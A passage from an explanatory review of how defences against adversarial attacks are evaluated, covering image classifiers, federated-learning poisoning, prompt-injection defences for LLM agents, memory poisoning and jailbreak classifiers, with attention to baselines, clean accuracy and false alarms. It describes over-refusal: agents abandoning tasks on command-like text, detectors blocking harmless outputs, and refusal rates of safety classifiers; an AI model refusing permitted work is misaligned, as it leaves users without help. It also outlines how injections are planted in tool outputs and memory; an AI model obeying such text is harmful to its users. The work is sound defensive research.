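With 40 cases, the differences in attack success are uncertain. MELON's apparent harm comes from a single case. If the DeBERTa detector had no effect, a gap as large as 7 successful attacks without it and 3 with it would still turn up about 31% of the time, on a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent. The same calculation gives about 6% for CaMeL's gap of 7 against 1, which is stronger evidence of an effect. The gap in utility between PromptArmor and the detector, 36 tasks against 16, is far too large to be chance.

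Chang and colleagues also chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had scored 0% on the original cases, so the contrast between the two sets is sharper than it would be for a model picked at random. The rewriting model could edit the user's task as well as the injection, so the sets may differ in more than the three chosen properties. Even with these caveats, the original cases do not work as a test of defences for this agent.

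A positive control can also go out of date. In the *Kairos* tests, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 47.0% of AgentDojo cases, so there were many successful attacks for a defence to prevent. If an evaluator upgrades the agent but keeps the old attacks, they may fail even without a defence, and every defence would then pass the test. Rerunning the old attacks on GPT-4.1 would show that the test software still works, but not that a defence helps the newer model.

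### Test images that are easy to defend

Image classification has the same problem when evaluators choose test images that are hard to attack. To measure how large the effect can be, Pestana, Liu and colleagues, in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, downloaded photographs from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three standard classifiers all labelled correctly. They then attacked each one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the model's gradient in small steps. With a budget ε of 0.01, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1% of the full brightness range. The attack failed on all three models for only 15,554 images, which formed the "robust" set.

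The researchers tested several classifiers on samples from this set and on a non-robust sample. One of the defences was Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random series of changes, such as blurring and compression, to each image before the model classifies it. These are the results for one classifier, a ResNet, under the PGD attack. The last column is calculated from the other two scores.

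| Test images | Budget ε | Accuracy with no defence (A) | Accuracy with BaRT (Da) | Defence benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 0.01 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 5.9 points |
| Robust | 0.01 | 99.8% | 93.9% | −5.9 points |
| Robust | 0.02 | 43.9% | 57.2% | 13.3 points |
| Robust | 0.04 | 17.5% | 34.9% | 17.4 points |

BaRT's highest score of the four, 93.9%, comes from the only result in which the defence did harm, which a reader could not tell from the scores with BaRT alone. The score is high because the attack hardly affected these images even without the defence. With four times the budget, the attack worked on the same images, and BaRT's score fell to 34.9% while its benefit rose to 17.4 points.

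The 99.8% is close to guaranteed, because Pestana and colleagues built the set from images on which the same attack had failed. On random samples of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for such tests, the attack brought each of three undefended models below 1% accuracy. The researchers say that some defence papers picked their test images by hand and then reported accuracy near 100%. Measuring the undefended model's accuracy under attack on the same images would reveal the problem.

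### Small gains over no defence

An attack can also work well on the undefended model and almost as well on the defended one. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) tested nine image defences, most of them from leading machine learning conferences, and compared them by the defence benefit, Da − A. Their attacker could not see inside the defended classifier but could send it images and use the labels it returned to train an imitation. The attacker then crafted adversarial images against the imitation and submitted them to the defended classifier.

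The researchers used two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). On each, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points over the undefended network, whichever of the study's methods the attacker used to craft the images. Some did worse than the undefended network, including one based on error-correcting codes, which did worse on CIFAR-10 except against an attacker who had only 1% of the training data.

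Buffer Zones was the only defence to gain more than 25 points on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. It runs several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation of the image, and rejects the image unless they all agree. Its largest version gained 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. BaRT gained more than 25 points only on Fashion-MNIST, where a version with six transformations lost 15 points of clean accuracy. The Odds are Odd, a statistical test for suspicious images, gained more than 25 points only on CIFAR-10.

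The 25-point mark is a judgement, and Mahmood and colleagues tie it to A, the undefended network's accuracy under attack. If A is already about 99%, they accept a defence that adds nothing, provided it does not lower accuracy. At about 85%, they think a gain of 10 points may be good. At about 40%, they want at least 25. A reader therefore needs A to judge whether a 10-point gain is respectable or poor. Their count of seven out of nine applies only to an attacker who cannot see the model's internals.

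### Systems that the attack barely damages

When A is close to C, the attack may be weak, or the system may be hard to damage. Chang and colleagues found that new attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna where the old ones had failed, so weak attacks were at least part of the explanation there. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) came closer to concluding that federated learning is hard to damage.

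Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on its owners' devices. A phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on local data and sends back only the resulting changes. A server averages the changes from many phones. An attacker who controls some of the phones can send changes that make the shared model worse. Researchers have designed many defences that replace the plain average with a method that discards or shrinks suspicious changes, so the undefended model is the one trained with the plain average.

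Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower general accuracy assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of participants. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for much lower limits. They think an attacker who can only tamper with the data on a phone (data poisoning) might reach 0.1% of participants, and one who breaks into the phone and rewrites its contribution directly (model poisoning) might reach 0.01%. They also designed stronger attacks of both kinds, so that any robustness they found would be harder to attribute to weak attacks.

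| Accuracy with plain averaging | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered the undefended model's accuracy by at most 2.0 points. Model poisoning lowered it by 10.0 points on FEMNIST and 9.0 on Purchase, with a tenth as many compromised participants. These results contradict several earlier papers, which had claimed that plain averaging fails with even one compromised participant. The researchers tested only attacks that lower general accuracy, so the results do not cover backdoors.

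A defence can also recover no more accuracy than the attack removes. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Taking the median of the contributions instead of their average lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.2% with no attack, a larger loss than the one it could have prevented. Krum, a rule that selects a single contribution, lowered accuracy to 46.9%. Capping the size of each contribution caused no measurable loss of accuracy without an attack, and the researchers found that it protected the model about as well as the elaborate rules did.

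The conclusion depends on the limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, which come from earlier surveys and discussions with practitioners. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning. That gave them better knowledge of real deployments than most academics have, and perhaps also an incentive to find those deployments safe. But their argument about cost, that an attacker would have to buy or hijack a vast number of phones and keep them undetected, is easy to check. Anyone who thinks a larger share is feasible would have to measure A again at that share.

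### Attacks that never reach the model

An agent can also avoid an attack by never coming across it. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection, and they report attacks that fail this way separately. The toolkit first records the agent doing a task with no attack. It then finds text the agent read that an outsider could have written, such as a product description. A language model writes an injection to go there and improves it over up to 12 rounds. The agent then restarts the task, and the toolkit inserts the injection when the agent reaches the chosen text. If the agent takes a different route, it may never reach that text.

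Wang and colleagues therefore calculate two rates:

net attack success rate = S / N

effective attack success rate = S / (N − U)

N is the number of attacks in the test, S is the number that succeeded, and U is the number confirmed never to have reached the agent's input. The net rate estimates how often an attacker who plants these injections succeeds against the system as it runs in practice. The effective rate estimates how often the attacker succeeds once the agent reaches the planted text.

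The table gives results for AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps for a personal assistant, with 48 attacks. The DRIFT defence uses the user's request to draw up a plan and a list of permitted arguments, then checks each tool call against them. All the agents run on DeepSeek-v4-flash except Meta-SecAlign, which here is a small model based on Llama.

| Defence | Successes (S) | Attacks left after removing U | Net rate | Effective rate | Clean utility |
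|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 41 | 50.0% | 58.5% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | 17 | 48 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 78.0% |
| MELON | 17 | 38 | 35.4% | 44.7% | 65.1% |
| DRIFT | 11 | 41 | 22.9% | 26.8% | 70.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 4 | 2.1% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| CaMeL | 0 | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |

Half of the attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, so the test passes as a positive control. PromptArmor and MELON have identical net rates, but with MELON, ten of the attacks never reached the agent. Meta-SecAlign has a net rate of only 2.1%, but 44 of its 48 attacks never reached the agent. Its low clean utility suggests that the agent often failed to get far enough into the task to encounter them. Its effective rate of 25.0% is not much use either, because it is based on one success in four attacks and has a 95% interval of about 1% to 81%.

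A system may not read an attack even when the attack reaches its intended place. Wang and colleagues warn that the link between CaMeL and the benchmark can pass CaMeL an unaltered copy of the data instead of the text with the injection. CaMeL's result of 0 out of 20 is therefore weak evidence that it resisted the attacks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, CaMeL's net rate was also zero, but removing U left no attacks, so the effective rate was 0/0, which is undefined. CaMeL completed none of these tasks even without an attack, so the zero net rate does not measure security.

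The effective rate also has a weakness, because each defence changes which attacks reach the agent. The 38 attacks that reached the agent defended by MELON may have been easier or harder than the 41 that reached the undefended agent. An evaluator could avoid this problem by comparing the two agents only on attacks that reached both. The net rate uses the same 48 attacks for every agent, but it counts technical failures as failed attacks. On Terminal-Bench, the evaluators could score only 30 of the 45 attacks on the undefended agent, and 20 of those succeeded. The success rate is therefore 66.7% among scored attacks, compared with a net rate of 44.4% and an effective rate of 52.6%, so the net rate may understate the undefended agent's vulnerability.

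### Systems with no undefended version

Some developers might fairly object that they can't provide A itself because their system has no undefended version to attack. A filter can be switched off for a test, but resistance to attacks that a model learned during training can't. Substitutes for A are usually available, though each measures something slightly different.

For a model with extra security training, the closest available undefended version is often the base model, the same model before that training. Neither of the recent injection studies includes this comparison for Meta-SecAlign. Wang and colleagues point out that their undefended agent uses DeepSeek while Meta-SecAlign is built on Llama, and that they did not report a run of the original Llama model. The fall from 50.0% to 2.1% therefore combines the effect of the training with the difference between the two models. In the tests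 by Chang and colleagues, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against both Meta-SecAlign-70B and the undefended GPT-5.6-Luna, but the 70B model might have done much worse without its security training.

A comparison with the base model reflects every effect of the extra training, including any loss of skill, so the evaluator also needs both models' clean scores.

Evaluators can also remove parts of a defence, as Carlini and colleagues recommended. This works well for a filter placed in front of a model, but less well for CaMeL, which combines a fixed plan with security rules on tool calls. Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL with rules that allowed every call, so any protection had to come from the fixed plan. Comparing that version with the full CaMeL would show what the rules add, but the stripped version is still a defended agent. BaRT's transformations are so severe that its classifier has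 to learn from transformed images. Without them, the classifier would face ordinary images that it was never trained to recognise, and a low A might reflect that mismatch.

For such a defence, a better control is a second model trained by the same recipe but without the defence. Mahmood and colleagues trained such a model, with the same network design, for almost all of their nine defences. They acknowledge a mismatch for k-Winner-Take-All, a defence that changes how signals pass between a network's layers. They built the defended network in one software library and the undefended network in another, and the defended network was slightly less accurate on ordinary images. They attribute this to the libraries, so part of its slightly worse performance under attack may have nothing to do with the defence.

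A defence's gain may also come from its added size. ComDefend, another of the nine, compresses and reconstructs each image with extra neural networks before classifying it. It gained 8.8 points on average on Fashion-MNIST. Mahmood and colleagues note that deeper networks tend to resist attacks crafted on an imitation, and they ask whether a larger ordinary network would have done as well. A control for ComDefend should therefore match both its size and its training data.

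Training a second model is cheap for small images and very expensive for a large language model. Outsiders usually can't do it for a commercial model and rarely have access to the base model. They can still test the attack on another model known to be vulnerable, which shows that the attack works but not what the security training contributed. If two finished models do a company's work equally well, but the same attacks often succeed against one and rarely against the other, the company can choose the second without knowing why it is safer. But a developer who credits the security training has to show what the model would have done without it.

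## What does a result hide when the defended model is not run on ordinary inputs?

A system that refuses every request is useless but has an attack success rate of zero, so an evaluation that reports only attack success can't distinguish it from an excellent defence. The task score under attack, Da, exposes this extreme case because a system that refuses everything completes no tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report an untargeted attack success rate, which is the share of attacked cases that do not count towards utility under attack. An agent that refuses everything scores 0% on the targeted rate and 100% on the untargeted one.

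Milder forms of the problem occur in real tests. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes AgentDojo trials in which no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt. In the logs, the agent often put off financial actions when the user's request left details open. The researchers therefore added a system prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Without that change, they could have credited a defence with stopping attacks that failed because the agent hesitated.

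Da alone doesn't show how much a defence lowers the score on ordinary inputs. Suppose the results for the invented image classifier omit Dc, the defended model's clean score. The undefended model scores 95% on ordinary images and 5% under attack, and the defended model scores 52% under attack. Two very different defences could produce these scores.

| | Better defence | Worse defence |
|---|---|---|
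| Defended clean score (Dc) | 88% | 55% |
| Defended attacked score (Da) | 52% | 52% |
| Defence benefit (Da − A) | 47 points | 47 points |
| Recovery | 52% | 52% |
| Clean cost (C − Dc) | 7 points | 40 points |
| Further loss under attack (Dc − Da) | 36 points | 3 points |

The worse defence gets almost half of ordinary images wrong, but a developer could still truthfully say that attacks lower its accuracy by only 3 points.

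### A lower attack success rate from a worse model

Many evaluators count attack success only over inputs that the model got right before the attack, since an attacker gains nothing by spoiling an answer that was already wrong. The rate is then

attack success rate = (Dc − Da) / Dc = 1 − Da / Dc

The attack success rate, counted only over images the model classifies correctly before the attack, is 1 − 52/88, or 41%, for the better defence and 1 − 52/55, or 5%, for the worse one. Both models get 52 of every 100 attacked images right, but the worse defence appears about eight times as secure because it gets fewer ordinary images right, which makes the denominator smaller.

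The formula assumes that the model gets an input right under attack only if it also got it right before the attack. For images, a careful worst-case count guarantees this, because the threat model permits leaving the image unchanged. Agents vary from run to run and may complete a task under attack that they failed without one, so their evaluators need to compare each case with and without the attack instead of dividing averages. Carlini and colleagues note that definitions of an adversarial example also differ between papers. Researchers often require that the model classified the original input correctly, but some require only that it gives the altered input a different label from the original.

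*GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) reports clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success side by side, so readers can see the effect in real results. The paper tests defences for text classifiers against attacks that replace words while trying to preserve meaning. Its own defence, also called GenFighter, paraphrases suspicious text until it resembles the training data, then combines the model's answers for several versions. RMLM, an earlier defence, adds random noise to a sentence and then repairs it. These results are for BERT, a widely used language model.

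| Data and attack | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews, BERT-Attack | None | 91.71% | 14.3% | 84.5% |
| SST-2 film reviews, BERT-Attack | RMLM | 85.94% | 14.2% | 83.6% |
| AG's News, TextFooler | RMLM | 93.79% | 77.1% | 16.6% |
| AG's News, TextFooler | GenFighter | 94.37% | 77.5% | 17.2% |

On the film reviews, RMLM has a lower attack success rate than the undefended model, but its accuracy under attack is no higher. On the news articles, RMLM has a lower attack success rate than GenFighter but also a lower accuracy under attack. Each attack ran on a sample of 1,000 texts, and the accuracies differ by only one text in the first comparison and four in the second. The comparisons therefore don't show which system is more robust, but they do show that the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking.

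A failed run also showed up in Islam and colleagues' clean scores. RoBERTa trained with FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training, scored 0.4% under one attack on AG's News, compared with 54.9% for the undefended model. Its clean accuracy was only 33.37% on a task with four classes, where guessing would give about 25% if the classes were equally common. The same method reached 95.22% with BERT, so something had probably gone wrong in training. The researchers left the RoBERTa model out of their comparison.

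### Robust training and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is learning and rewards correct answers, but it often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, offers an influential explanation for this drop.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" constructs a problem with two classes, one reliable feature and many weak ones. Suppose the reliable feature matches the class in 95% of examples, and no small alteration can change it. Each weak feature is mostly noise but leans slightly towards the right class. A model that averages enough weak features classifies more than 99% of ordinary examples correctly. However, an attacker can shift every weak feature slightly so that they all lean towards the wrong class, and the average then almost always indicates that class. A model that uses only the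 reliable feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so it is more robust, but its clean accuracy is more than 4 points lower.

No cleverer model can escape the conflict in this problem. If p is the share of examples in which the reliable feature is right, then

Da ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − Dc)

With p = 95%, a model with 99% clean accuracy can score at most 19% under attack, which is 19 times its 1% clean error rate. This is because an attacked example usually looks like an ordinary example of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. Any rule that classifies the attacked example correctly will misclassify the ordinary one. That combination of features appears in 95% of attacked examples but only 5% of ordinary ones, which gives the factor of 19.

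TRADES, a training method from 2019, lets developers adjust the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. It splits the error under attack into the error on ordinary inputs and the error that the attack adds. For the better invented defence, the 48% error under attack consists of 12 points of ordinary error and 36 added by the attack. TRADES trains a model to reduce its ordinary error and to keep its output stable when an input changes within the attacker's budget. Giving stability more weight usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

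Researchers later disputed whether real data make this loss of accuracy on clean inputs unavoidable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured standard image collections and found that images of different classes were farther apart than the usual attacks could bridge. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists in principle for those images, and they attributed the observed loss to training methods. Their finding is consistent with the theorem, which applies to data whose classes overlap under attack, but it means that a developer can't justify a large loss of clean accuracy just by citing the theorem.

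Experiments on language model agents show a trade-off, but also that it can be improved. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained two small models to resist prompt injections and tested them on AgentDojo. They collected training attacks with three automated attackers: the existing RL-Hammer and PISmith, and their own PIPETTE-Red, which is rewarded for finding new kinds of attack. They used each collection for both imitation training and reinforcement learning. Imitation training teaches the agent to copy the actions it took on the same task without an attack. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act and rewards it only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

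The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose clean utility was 40.21% before training. Attack success is the highest rate among three attacks that the researchers did not use in training.

| Source of training attacks | Training method | Highest attack success | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Imitation | 15.0% | 15.46% |
| RL-Hammer | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 29.90% |
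| PISmith | Imitation | 20.0% | 16.49% |
| PISmith | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.77% |
| PIPETTE-Red | Imitation | 5.0% | 29.90% |
| PIPETTE-Red | Reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 35.05% |

For each source of attacks, imitation gave the lower attack success rate and the lower clean utility. The same was true in all three comparisons on the other model, Qwen3-4B. A reader who saw only the attack success rates would choose imitation every time. With RL-Hammer's attacks, that choice would give an agent that completed 15 of 97 ordinary tasks instead of 39. Each attack success rate comes from only 40 cases, so the 10-point gap with RL-Hammer's attacks is a difference of four cases.

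On Llama, training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave both lower attack success and higher clean utility than training on the other two collections. He et al. suggest that imitation makes an agent refuse or abandon a task when an ordinary document contains text phrased as a command. Reinforcement learning penalises unfinished tasks, but it gives zero reward both to an agent that stops too early and to one that obeys the attacker, so the agent gets little information about what to correct.

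Their remedy scores each piece of the agent's output separately. During training, they compare how likely the agent is to produce that piece when told to ignore the injection and when told to obey it, then reinforce the pieces that are more likely when it is told to ignore the injection. They also train the agent to check that each planned action serves the user's request. After training with this method and PIPETTE-Red's attacks, Llama completed 40 of the 97 clean tasks, compared with 39 before any training. The one-task difference is not evidence of an improvement, but the large losses had disappeared.

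### Harmless documents that look like attacks

Filters and detectors lower the clean score by interfering with harmless inputs. A filter that alters images to disrupt an attack may also remove details the classifier needs. A detector may reject a harmless image or withhold a harmless document from an agent. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites an AgentDojo test in which a detector cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. That drop of 27.5 points equals about 27 of the benchmark's 97 user tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a detector that left almost the same defended score, but their baseline was higher, so the clean score fell by 41.5 points.

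Most detectors give each input a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which to reject an input. A stricter threshold rejects more attacks but also more harmless inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators of detectors to report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs rejected at every threshold. They add that users may accept a system that rejects adversarial images but still need it to classify images with simple noise correctly.

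Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms on the kind of text that an agent's detector has to screen. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for all 97 AgentDojo user tasks without running a language model, collected the 339 harmless outputs, and ran fifteen detectors on them. The last column of the table shows how many injections each detector still caught when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs. The other columns use the default threshold.

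| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one flag | Injections caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

False alarms accumulate over a task because the detector screens every output. If it flags each harmless output independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with n outputs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 outputs, so PIGuard's false-alarm rate of 29.5% per output would affect about 71% of tasks. The actual figure is lower, 59.8%, probably because the flags cluster in certain tasks. One output that PIGuard flagged was a plain confirmation that the agent had updated a password.

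The ordinary inputs in this test must be the kind that the detector will receive in use. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. A developer who tested it on web pages would have expected almost no false alarms. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections at a 1% false-alarm rate on BIPIA, another injection benchmark, but Liu found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data.

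Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. By that count, an agent with PIGuard could complete at most 39 of the 97 tasks. But when he and colleagues ran real agents on AgentDojo without attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 62 of 97 tasks with PIGuard and 60 without it. One likely reason for the difference is that they discarded the flagged output and let the agent continue, and an agent can often do without a confirmation message. Their threshold or the format of the text may also have differed. Liu's figure therefore measures how often PIGuard would interfere, and measuring how many tasks fail as a result requires a full agent run.

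### Defences that isolate the agent

Isolation reduces the influence of outside text on an agent's actions. CaMeL's fixed plan, for example, causes trouble when a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, because the agent makes the plan before it reads the text that determines the right actions. MELON's check for tool calls caused by an injection can also stop legitimate calls.

He et al. compared eight defences on AgentDojo, including their complete system, PIPETTE. The attacked scores are averages over five static attacks with 420 cases each, and the clean scores come from the 97 user tasks. The results are for Qwen3-4B, with the drop in clean score calculated from the published scores.

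| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Clean utility | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% | 0 |
| Spotlighting | 29.14% | 43.33% | 57.73% | 4.1 points |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.10% | 49.14% | 60.82% | 1.0 point |
| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% | −2.1 points |
| PIGuard | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% | −2.1 points |
| DataSentinel | 23.38% | 36.10% | 57.73% | 4.1 points |
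| MELON | 3.86% | 37.67% | 54.64% | 7.2 points |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% | 4.1 points |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% | −3.1 points |

PromptGuard and PIGuard do not visibly reduce utility on clean inputs, but both reduce it under attack. When they detect an injection, they discard the whole document, including the information the agent needs for the user's task. A good clean score therefore does not guarantee a good task score under attack. PIPETTE has the best result in every column, but its developers ran the comparison, so independent researchers would need to repeat it.

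Small drops in clean utility in this table are uncertain because each task is worth about one point. With CaMeL, Qwen3-4B completed four fewer tasks and Llama-3.1-8B completed one more, which raised the latter's clean utility from 40.21% to 41.24%. In the *Kairos* tests with GPT-4.1, CaMeL lowered clean utility by 44.7 points, which chance can't explain. The agents and perhaps the implementations differed, so an evaluator can't assume that a defence will lower clean utility by the same amount on another agent.

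### Small costs and false causes

Bhowmik tested defences without running any attacks, so his study measures only C and Dc. It concerns memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's long-term memory and the agent later retrieves it as fact. He used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public test of memory. An agent read the conversations, stored memories and answered 255 questions, of which 200 had answers in the text. He ran each set-up three times with the same model, memory software and judge.

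Two of his four defences use fixed rules. Sanitisation blocks turns that contain phrases typical of injections, and provenance checking blocks turns that did not come from the user. The other two use a language model. Anomaly detection assesses each turn before the agent stores anything from it, and the reranker assesses each memory when the agent retrieves it.

| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
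|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 points | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 points | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories judged |

All four changes are gains, but Bhowmik does not claim that the defences improved the agent. Sanitisation and provenance checking never blocked anything, yet the score on one conversation moved by 6.1 points with one and 9.1 with the other, because the agent had stored somewhat different memories in different runs. The gain from anomaly detection is within that range. The 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimates, so the tests could easily have missed a loss of one or two points.

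The reranker did more harm than its accuracy score suggests. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator and Bhowmik examined 50 of the withheld memories and found grounds for distrust in only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but the agent went from a right answer to a wrong one in only three of those cases. It usually had enough other memories to answer from. A user with harder questions or fewer stored memories might lose more, so the number of harmless items blocked is useful even when accuracy on ordinary inputs appears unchanged.

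An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the agents with and without the reranker used different language models. Bhowmik later ran the reranker agent's model without a defence and found that changing the model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5 points were too few to distinguish from chance. C and Dc, like A and Da, therefore need to come from the same model.

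A defence that never acts, the opposite of a system that refuses everything, doesn't reduce clean performance but doesn't stop attacks either. Provenance checking could not have acted in this test, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. An owner therefore couldn't use its lack of effect on clean performance here to predict its effect on data from mixed sources.

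### Refusals in deployed language models

Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that sound similar, a fault called over-refusal. XSTest, a 2023 test set, checks for this with 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts but fail all the safe ones.

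*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence against jailbreaks in which separate models check what users ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic trained these classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When announcing the system, Anthropic reported that the classifiers reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% on a set of synthetic attacks. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, equivalent to 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

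The agent tests above could not detect a difference of 0.38 points, because each of their 97 tasks is worth more than one point. The 0.38 figure is itself a rough estimate based on 19 conversations, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. For a service with a million conversations a day, the difference between those limits is about 4,000 refusals a day.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less computation and refuses less. It judges an answer together with the question that prompted it, because some jailbreaks had disguised the answer so that it made sense only in context. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more computation. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds some computation but does not by itself lead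 to a refusal.

In a trial that ran alongside the live service, the complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The earlier system's figure was 0.38%, but that measured an increase in refusals, whereas some of the conversations flagged in the trial might have ended in a refusal even without the classifiers. Some flags may also be correct, since real traffic can include dangerous requests. Both points suggest that the new system would disrupt harmless conversations in less than 0.05% of traffic, provided that the trial's traffic was typical.

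Cunningham and colleagues also compared an early version of the new approach with the older design. They set both to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, 0.1% of those in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so neither could look safer by refusing more often. Paid testers then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions.

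| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Early version of the new approach | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |

The new version's rate is about half the old one's, but the counts are small. By a rough calculation that treats the discoveries as independent, if both systems were equally vulnerable, two or fewer of the 15 discoveries would be in the new one about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the complete system is stronger in one respect, because in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's.

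The early version used about 50% more compute than the older design, while the complete system used less than a fortieth as much as the early version. Applying those ratios to the original 23.7% would put the added compute near 1%, although the researchers used different underlying models.

An average over all traffic can still hide a high refusal rate for a few users. The classifiers look for content about weapons, so their false alarms probably fall mostly on people who ask about chemistry, biology or nuclear physics. If such questions made up 1% of conversations and accounted for all the false alarms, a refusal rate of 0.05% overall would mean 5% for those users. An evaluator would need a separate clean score for harmless questions in these subjects to measure that rate.

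## Must the defended model face the same attack as the undefended one?

Running the same attack inputs on the model with and without the defence changes only one thing, as a controlled experiment should, so the evaluator can credit the defence with any difference in results. However, that difference measures protection only against attackers who don't react. Real attackers study a defence once it is in use and change their inputs until some get through.

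An evaluator can satisfy both demands by fixing the rules of the attack and letting the inputs vary. Both models face the same threat model and the same budget, and the attacker does as much damage as possible to each. For an image classifier, the two attacked scores are

A = average over test images of min 1[f(x′) = y], for x′ in S(x)

Da = average over test images of min 1[g(x′) = y], for x′ in S(x)

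where f is the undefended model, g is the defended one, y is the right label and S(x) is the set of altered images that the threat model permits. The term 1[…] is 1 if the model gives the right label and 0 if it does not. S(x) is the same in both lines, but the image that does the damage usually differs.

If the evaluator instead shows g the images that fooled f, each image is only one member of S(x), so the score can't be lower than the true Da and may be far higher. This score measures transfer, or whether inputs made to fool one model also fool another. The evaluator has tailored the attack to only one of the two models, so using identical inputs doesn't make the comparison fair.

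In the invented example, suppose the defended classifier scored 52% on images made to attack the undefended model. An adaptive attack with the same budget ε then lowers its score to 8%.

| | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked baseline (A) | 5% | 5% |
| Defended attacked score (Da) | 52% | 8% |
| Defence benefit | 47 points | 3 points |
| Recovery | 52% | 3% |
| Clean cost | 7 points | 7 points |

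The loss of accuracy on clean images is still 7 points, because the clean setting has no attack. The owner now accepts that loss to gain 3 points under attack.

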